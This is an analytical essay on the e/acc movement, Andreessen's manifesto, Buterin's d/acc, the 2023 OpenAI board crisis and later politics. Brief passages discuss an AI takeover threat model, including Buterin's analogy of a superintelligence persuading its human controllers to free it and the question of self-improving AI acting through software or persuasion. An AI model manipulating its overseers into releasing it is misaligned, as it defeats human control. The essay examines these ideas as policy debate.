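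The headline of Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) raises the question of a "Second Amendment for AI", after the American right to bear arms. Widely held weapons can deter an attacker who fears retaliation, but they do nothing against a virus. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin says decentralising AI may avert a dictatorship by whichever group one fears, but doesn't solve the problem of attack being easier than defence. When attack is easier, people face a constant danger of catastrophe, or of someone who offers to protect them and then takes over permanently.

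Buterin also doubts that a balance among AIs would last. Ethereum's developers tried for years to stop any one program from dominating their network, and only that deliberate effort cut the share of the leading program, Prysm, from above 70% to under 45%. An AI that could improve itself might pull ahead much faster than such a program. Verdon answers that it could not, because an AI needs many costly samples from nature, or from an accurate simulation, before it can control the physical world. He concluded this from nearly a decade of using AI to engineer matter. His argument is a real reason to doubt an overnight takeover through nanotechnology, but it is less reassuring about an AI that acts through software or persuasion.

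### Baptists and bootleggers

In the June 2023 essay, Andreessen borrows the economists' story of "Baptists and Bootleggers". Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought alcohol was evil, and bootleggers profited from the ban. In AI, he argues, the Baptists sincerely fear disaster, while the bootleggers are executives who want the government to keep out their competitors. Large companies can spread the cost of compliance over far more revenue than a start-up can. In the manifesto he lists "regulatory capture" among his enemies.

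Verdon goes further, fearing that big companies and government will form a cartel with a monopoly on AI. He wants a "separation of AI and state". He calls safety "the perfect cover for centralization of power" because someone who has reached 99.99% safety can always ask for another nine, and for more surveillance to get it. He also calls concentrated power over AI one of the biggest existential risks, so he accepts the idea of existential risk, which Andreessen lists first in the demoralisation campaign.

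The warning about regulatory capture is sound, but it does not disprove the danger. Bootleggers profited from Prohibition, but alcohol still caused liver disease. Airlines also face the demand for another nine, and at some point regulators decide that the next nine costs too much. Much depends on the details of the rule. Verdon said that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 would lead to everybody registering their graphics chips with the government. But the order's reporting requirement for trained models began at $10^{26}$ operations, far more than a student with a few chips could run.

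Accelerationists have interests of their own. 404 Media pointed out that venture capitalists gain if markets alone decide how people use AI. Brian Merchant, who wrote a history of the Luddites, told the site that they had objected to employers using machines to control them, and that critics today likewise want more say. Verdon's company, Extropic, is developing an alternative to the AI chips whose concentrated supply he warns about. These interests don't prove either man wrong, but arguments about motive apply to both sides.

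Smith also questions the economics. He notes that the transistor and generative AI both came out of the laboratories of giant companies, because monopoly profits let those companies pay for research that mostly benefited others. He would rather use big business and the state to promote innovation than treat them as its enemies.

Buterin shares the fear of concentrated power. In small polls on three platforms, he asked people to suppose that AI was too dangerous for general use and to choose between a monopoly with a ten-year head start and a ten-year delay for everyone. Each platform voted on three possible monopolists: a company, a government and an international body. Delay won all nine votes, seven of them by at least two to one. His followers are not a representative sample of the public, and he did not offer unrestricted development as an option. Still, the result counts against the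 assumption that people who distrust central control must want acceleration.

### Defence first

Buterin published "My techno-optimism" on 27 November 2023, six weeks after the manifesto. He accepts much of the case for speed, writing that gains in life expectancy have outweighed even the world wars and that a decade's delay would do enormous harm. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its pace. New technology often solves problems that earlier technology caused, but only if people set out to solve them. He credits the ozone layer's recovery to governments signing the Montreal Protocol rather than to an "inexorable 'techno-capital machine'".

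Vitalik Buterin's proposal, d/acc, is to speed up the technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. The "d" stands for defence, and also for decentralisation, democracy and differential. His examples include cleaner indoor air, open-source vaccines that people can make locally, secure operating systems, and tools that help communities agree on facts. He credits the idea to effective altruists, who call it differential technology development. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, Buterin's essay won praise from people who wanted to speed up AI and from their opponents. The physicist Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, preferred d/acc to both e/acc and doomerism, and shared Buterin's doubt that profit alone steers technology well.

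The plan addresses Andreessen's complaint that safety advocates only tell people to stop, because it gives engineers something to build. One gap is that the same biological knowledge can help make a vaccine or a virus, as Buterin more or less concedes when he says that some technologies fall on both sides. Another is that governments might not have as much time to negotiate over a dangerous AI as they had to negotiate over the ozone layer.

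Buterin admits that better defences do not solve the problem of superintelligence. He asks readers to imagine being legally enslaved to an eight-year-old and to consider how long they would need to talk the child into signing a document to free them. Humans who gave orders to a far cleverer machine would be in the child's position. He tentatively proposes that people merge with AI, at first through brain-computer interfaces and perhaps one day by running human minds on computers.

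Verdon also expects people to augment themselves with AI, so the two men's long-term hopes are closer than their slogans suggest. In March 2026 they were still arguing about how to get there, including whether slowing AI down is realistic or even desirable, in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), an episode of the a16z crypto show, a podcast from Andreessen's firm. Buterin had said in 2023 that he wanted an open-source movement that takes security seriously, not proprietary companies or venture capital funds, to lead the work on machines that read and write to the brain.

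## Did the essay unite accelerationists against AI safety in late 2023?

On 7 October 2023, the technology news site The Information ran a report on e/acc under a headline that began "It's a Cult" and described the movement as "taking over Silicon Valley". So e/acc already had some fame and a reputation for unity when Andreessen's manifesto appeared nine days later. By the end of the year, America's commerce secretary had warned against the movement, the New York Times had profiled it, and Verdon had talked for nearly three hours on the Lex Fridman Podcast. The essay contributed to this attention, but a boardroom crisis at OpenAI in November did more to bring accelerationists together, mostly by giving them a common enemy.

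### How e/acc received the essay

There is little evidence of how the founders reacted. Neither Verdon nor bayeslord seems to have published a considered response in October, though both used Twitter heavily and may well have praised the essay there. On the Lex Fridman Podcast at the end of December, Verdon praised Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk and talked about Buterin's d/acc, but mentioned neither Andreessen nor his essay. When he referred to "the manifesto", he meant the text that he and bayeslord had written in 2022. He may not have intended a snub, since Fridman never asked about the essay, but the omission would be odd if the movement had united around it.

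The founders also took a milder position on safety work than the essay did, at least when speaking seriously. Andreessen lists "risk management" as one of the names the demoralisation campaign goes by. Bayeslord, quoted in The New Atlantis, said he didn't want to see another tweet claiming that e/acc opposed work on alignment (making AI systems do what people want). He called reliability engineering valuable and added that he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". Verdon told Fridman that he would probably support AI safety himself if nobody were working on it, and that e/acc existed to restore a balance. As Beff, he was harsher and called doomers "instrumental to forces of evil".

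Andreessen did not present the essay as a charter for e/acc either. In an interview with the economics writer James Pethokoukis soon after publication, he said he writes when he reaches "a boiling point", and that start-up founders were tired of hearing they were evil for trying something new (Pethokoukis, in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*). He imagined his reader as a 22-year-old choosing between working in government, joining a big company and founding a start-up in a garage. He said the essay would have been worth writing if it reached another dozen Elon Musks. He thought its ideas had been "totally conventional" thirty years earlier.

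Andreessen's firm released a podcast about the essay on 21 October (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023, *Why It's Time to Be A Techno-Optimist*). A listener asked what "effective pessimism" would look like, and how people who want to reduce risks could avoid wasting their time on moral panic. Andreessen conceded that people have used virtually every technology for harm as well as good, but he recommended accelerating technology as much as possible and dealing with problems as they arise (transcript in StationLM, 2026, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*). This is very close to e/acc, but in his answer he credited the approach to the history of modern civilisation and did not name the movement.

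He also disagreed with e/acc's usual claim that acceleration is unstoppable. When the conversation turned to a remark by Andy Grove, the former head of the chipmaker Intel, that nobody can hold progress back, Andreessen objected that although governments hadn't banned steel, they had effectively banned civilian nuclear power.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November. Andreessen posted "E/acc!" the next afternoon (Lichtenberg, 2023, *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*). He also reposted a thread started by Matt Parlmer, who runs a manufacturing company. Parlmer told "doomer people" that they had taken their shot and that polite company would shun them for some time. Beff replied that this had always been the effective altruists' plan: "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." He advised his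 followers to make sure their own boards were "e/acc-friendly". David Sacks, an investor close to Musk, wanted Altman reinstated, the directors replaced by founders and investors, and the non-profit turned into an ordinary company.

Accelerationists were most visibly united in 2023 on the weekend after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the most famous man in AI. The manifesto had named abstract enemies such as "stagnation" and "the precautionary principle", but accelerationists could now point to a specific board, two of whose members had ties to effective altruism.

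They had agreed on whom to blame before anyone outside OpenAI knew the reason. Lichtenberg noted that the company hadn't fully explained the decision, although several reports pointed to worries about safety. A law firm later investigated. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the decision came from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. Directors who worry about AI may well demand more candour from a chief executive than others would, so the dispute was not wholly separate from safety. But there is little evidence for Beff's story of a long-planned infiltration.

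Altman was an awkward hero for the movement. In May 2023 he had signed a public statement that named extinction from AI as a risk, and he had told the Senate that OpenAI wanted to work with the government. The accelerationists could have called him a bootlegger, Andreessen's term for someone who supports regulation in order to profit from it, but they defended him because he had been fired by a board they associated with AI safety.

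Musk is also hard to place in either camp. Lichtenberg puts him at the head of the doomers, but Musk had praised Beff's memes with a row of flame emojis. Verdon admitted to Fridman that Musk's support for AI regulation was "somewhat" of a contradiction. He thought he and Musk agreed on the need for competition, and told people to judge Musk by his companies rather than his warnings.

Altman returned within five days, and the two directors with ties to EA left the board. Verdon nonetheless told Fridman the following month that effective altruists were "literally controlling the board of OpenAI".

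### A rival, or a fork?

Buterin published his essay on d/acc ten days after the firing. He borrowed Andreessen's term for the title, "My techno-optimism", and changed one letter of "e/acc" to make "d/acc". Verdon treated d/acc as a "fork", the programmers' term for a copy of a project developed in a new direction. He described it to Fridman as an attempt at a middle ground between e/acc and AI safety, and he welcomed such variants because a movement with many of them is hard to "pinpoint and stop".

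Verdon used the same argument when Fridman asked whether e/acc was a cult. He replied that its members joke about thermodynamics being their god but have no robes or ceremonies. He said it had no formal organisation and that anyone who disliked part of it was free to defect, which cults don't usually allow.

E/acc already had many forks before the manifesto. On 7 September a Twitter user joked about having to "name 10 e/acc forks", and in December Santiago Cortés counted at least seven in *E/acc rising*. This looseness protects e/acc from the charge of being a cult, but makes it hard to say what its members agree on. Counting rivals as forks also makes disagreement look like growth, and d/acc is more of a rival than Verdon allowed. Buterin wants people to decide which technologies should come first, whereas under e/acc's tenets, people should have faith that the process will sort them out.

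### Forbes names Verdon

On 1 December 2023, Forbes identified Verdon as the man behind the Beff account (Baker-White (2023), in *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?*). Reporters first matched details Beff had revealed about himself with public facts about Verdon. Catalin Grigoras, director of the National Center for Media Forensics, then compared recordings of Beff with talks by Verdon. Forbes wrote that the speaker in one recording was 2,954,870 times more likely to be Verdon than any other person.

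A number like that is normally a likelihood ratio. It compares how well the recording fits two possibilities, that Verdon is speaking and that someone else is. To get the odds that the speaker really is Verdon, one has to multiply it by the odds before the test:

$$\text{odds after}=2{,}954{,}870\times\text{odds before}$$

If Forbes had picked Verdon at random from the world's 8 billion people, the odds after the voice test would still have been about 2,700 to one against his being Beff. If the biographical clues had already narrowed the field to a thousand people, the test would have made the odds about 3,000 to one in favor. The biographical clues therefore mattered as much as the voice test. Verdon then confirmed that he was Beff.

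He told Fridman that the reporters had also searched regulatory filings and looked at his private Facebook account. They contacted his investors, who warned him that the story was coming. He confirmed his identity because "they had me cornered", and Extropic had to announce its $14.1 million funding round earlier than planned.

Forbes said the article was in the public interest because Beff's influence was growing. Pirate Wires' *Thot Police Forbes Has Doxed Beff* accused the magazine of naming him against his wishes and interviewing him "under extreme emotional duress". Verdon argued that pseudonyms let people criticise the powerful, who now knew where to apply pressure to silence him. His argument has force, and Forbes did not accuse him of a crime. But he was trying to influence AI policy, and his followers could not have known that he ran a hardware company that might profit if others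 shared his worries about the chip supply. On balance, the company is a better reason to name him than the size of his following.

The manifesto probably made Verdon more of a target. Baker-White named him because of his influence, and her article opens with Andreessen's description of Beff as a patron saint, before the compliments from Tan and Musk. The essay's most direct effect on e/acc may therefore have been to help end its founder's anonymity.

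Exposure made him more outspoken. He and bayeslord soon gave their side of the story on the podcast Moment of Zen, in an episode that also covered what e/acc should do next. By the end of December he was speaking under his own name on Fridman's much larger show.

### Warnings from Washington

The day after the Forbes article, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned against "effective acceleration", as she called it, and the old Silicon Valley habit of moving fast and breaking things. "You can't break things when you are talking about AI," she said at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California.

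In a March Twitter Space that The New Atlantis quotes, the musician Grimes had warned e/acc's founders that they were "freaking people out" and driving non-profits to campaign for regulation, and that powerful people were watching. Verdon had knowingly accepted some of that risk. He told Fridman that e/acc was "literally trying to polarize the tech ecosystem" so that a serious conversation could follow. He also said that memes had let the movement grow unnoticed, because it is hard to argue with a cartoon frog without looking undignified.

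The New York Times profile, published on 10 December, gave the subculture's motto as "Go, Go, Go". By then some journalists no longer distinguished the essay from the movement. At the end of the month, *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* (Mollman, 2023) listed the columnist Ezra Klein among e/acc's critics and quoted his attack on "reactionary futurism", which came from a column about Andreessen's manifesto.

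### How much did the essay add?

Verdon said that his Beff Jezos account had just reached 50,000 followers when Forbes contacted him. Santiago Cortés, writing shortly after the unmasking, gives 67,100, an increase of about a third. Some of the new followers were surely curious about him rather than persuaded by his views. Without a count from early October, before the manifesto appeared, nobody can tell how many of the first 50,000 came because of it.

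The e/acc label on Twitter profiles is a better sign of allegiance, but it began spreading too early for the essay to have been the cause. Andreessen and Tan had both adopted it before the manifesto. Daniel Bashir, an engineer and an editor of the AI magazine The Gradient, told Santiago Cortés that he had seen it on more and more profiles a few months before December. By the time of the unmasking, "several dozen" prominent Silicon Valley figures had begun to align themselves with e/acc, according to Baker-White. Those named by The New Atlantis include Chris Prucha, a co-founder of the software company Notion, and Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former government official.

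In her New Atlantis article, Asparouhova explains the movement's rise without mentioning the manifesto. She starts with the public's anger at technology companies after the 2016 election, which left many engineers ashamed of their work. Then ChatGPT made AI famous, and in March 2023 more than a thousand people, many of them AI researchers, signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months. Effective accelerationists were disheartened to see technologists turning against their own inventions. Asparouhova, who is sympathetic to e/acc, and 404 Media, which is scornful of it, agree that the movement was gaining ground without the essay.

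The essay brought e/acc to people who had never heard of it. Vice and Fortune linked the two within days, and on 10 November, a week before the OpenAI crisis, Munich's Süddeutsche Zeitung presented the essay as e/acc thinking. Andreessen already supported e/acc, but a published tribute is easier for journalists to quote than a word on a Twitter profile. The essay's list of enemies added less, since e/acc had mocked AI safety and EA from the start.

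The essay made the accelerationist alliance against AI safety better known, but there is little sign that it created it. If Andreessen had never published it, OpenAI's board would presumably still have fired Altman. Andreessen had used the e/acc label since the summer, so he could still have posted "E/acc!". Forbes might also have looked into Beff anyway, though perhaps later.

### Trump and the "decel president"

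Fridman wondered in December 2023 whether doomers and accelerationists might divide along party lines. Verdon replied that e/acc was neither left-wing nor right-wing but a matter of "up versus down". He cited polls that found its supporters fairly balanced politically, and Asparouhova reports an informal Twitter poll with the same result. These unscientific polls suggest that e/acc was not simply a Republican movement. Still, Verdon saw a partisan divide forming, because he thought people who wanted more regulation were siding with the doomers. Andreessen told Pethokoukis that he had tried to make the manifesto bipartisan, and that one could read it as the economic policy of Bill Clinton and Al Gore.

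In July 2024 Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, published "The Little Tech Agenda", which called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. They promised to judge politicians on that issue alone. Later that month both men backed Donald Trump for president, citing the Biden administration's approach to cryptocurrency and AI and its proposed tax on unrealised capital gains. This programme was much narrower than e/acc's, and people who wanted civilisation to climb the Kardashev scale had no particular reason to care about taxes on investors' unrealised gains.

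The technology founder Mark Pincus invoked effective accelerationism by name when he welcomed Trump's election. Accelerationists won a policy victory on Trump's first day in office, when he revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which Verdon had opposed.

404 Media's complaint that the technology industry backed Trump for acceleration but got a "decel president" has some merit. Tariffs on metals raised the cost of building data centres, and a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas made foreign engineers harder to hire. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, though it lifted them within three weeks. The e/acc movement wanted the "separation of AI and state", so having officials decide who abroad may use an American model is close to what it most feared. The manifesto's position on export controls is less clear, because Andreessen wants both free markets and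 a strong America, and the controls bring those aims into conflict.

404 Media goes too far in treating this as harm that effective accelerationists did to themselves. A few rich investors supported Trump, but if the 2023 polls were even roughly right, many people with "e/acc" in their profiles did not share those investors' politics. The site's headline also blames "Big Tech", although Andreessen had campaigned in the name of small companies against large ones.

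Andreessen has kept up his connection with e/acc. In August 2025 his firm posted an episode in which he discusses e/acc's thermodynamic roots, a subject he had left out of the manifesto (Andreessen and Ellis (2025), in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*). The firm re-released the October 2023 podcast on 1 January 2026, introducing the essay as an argument for growth, progress and abundance (Horowitz and Andreessen (2026), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*). Verdon has also kept making his case. Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview recorded for a documentary, covers the centralisation of power and whether to pause AI, both of which he was already arguing about in 2023.
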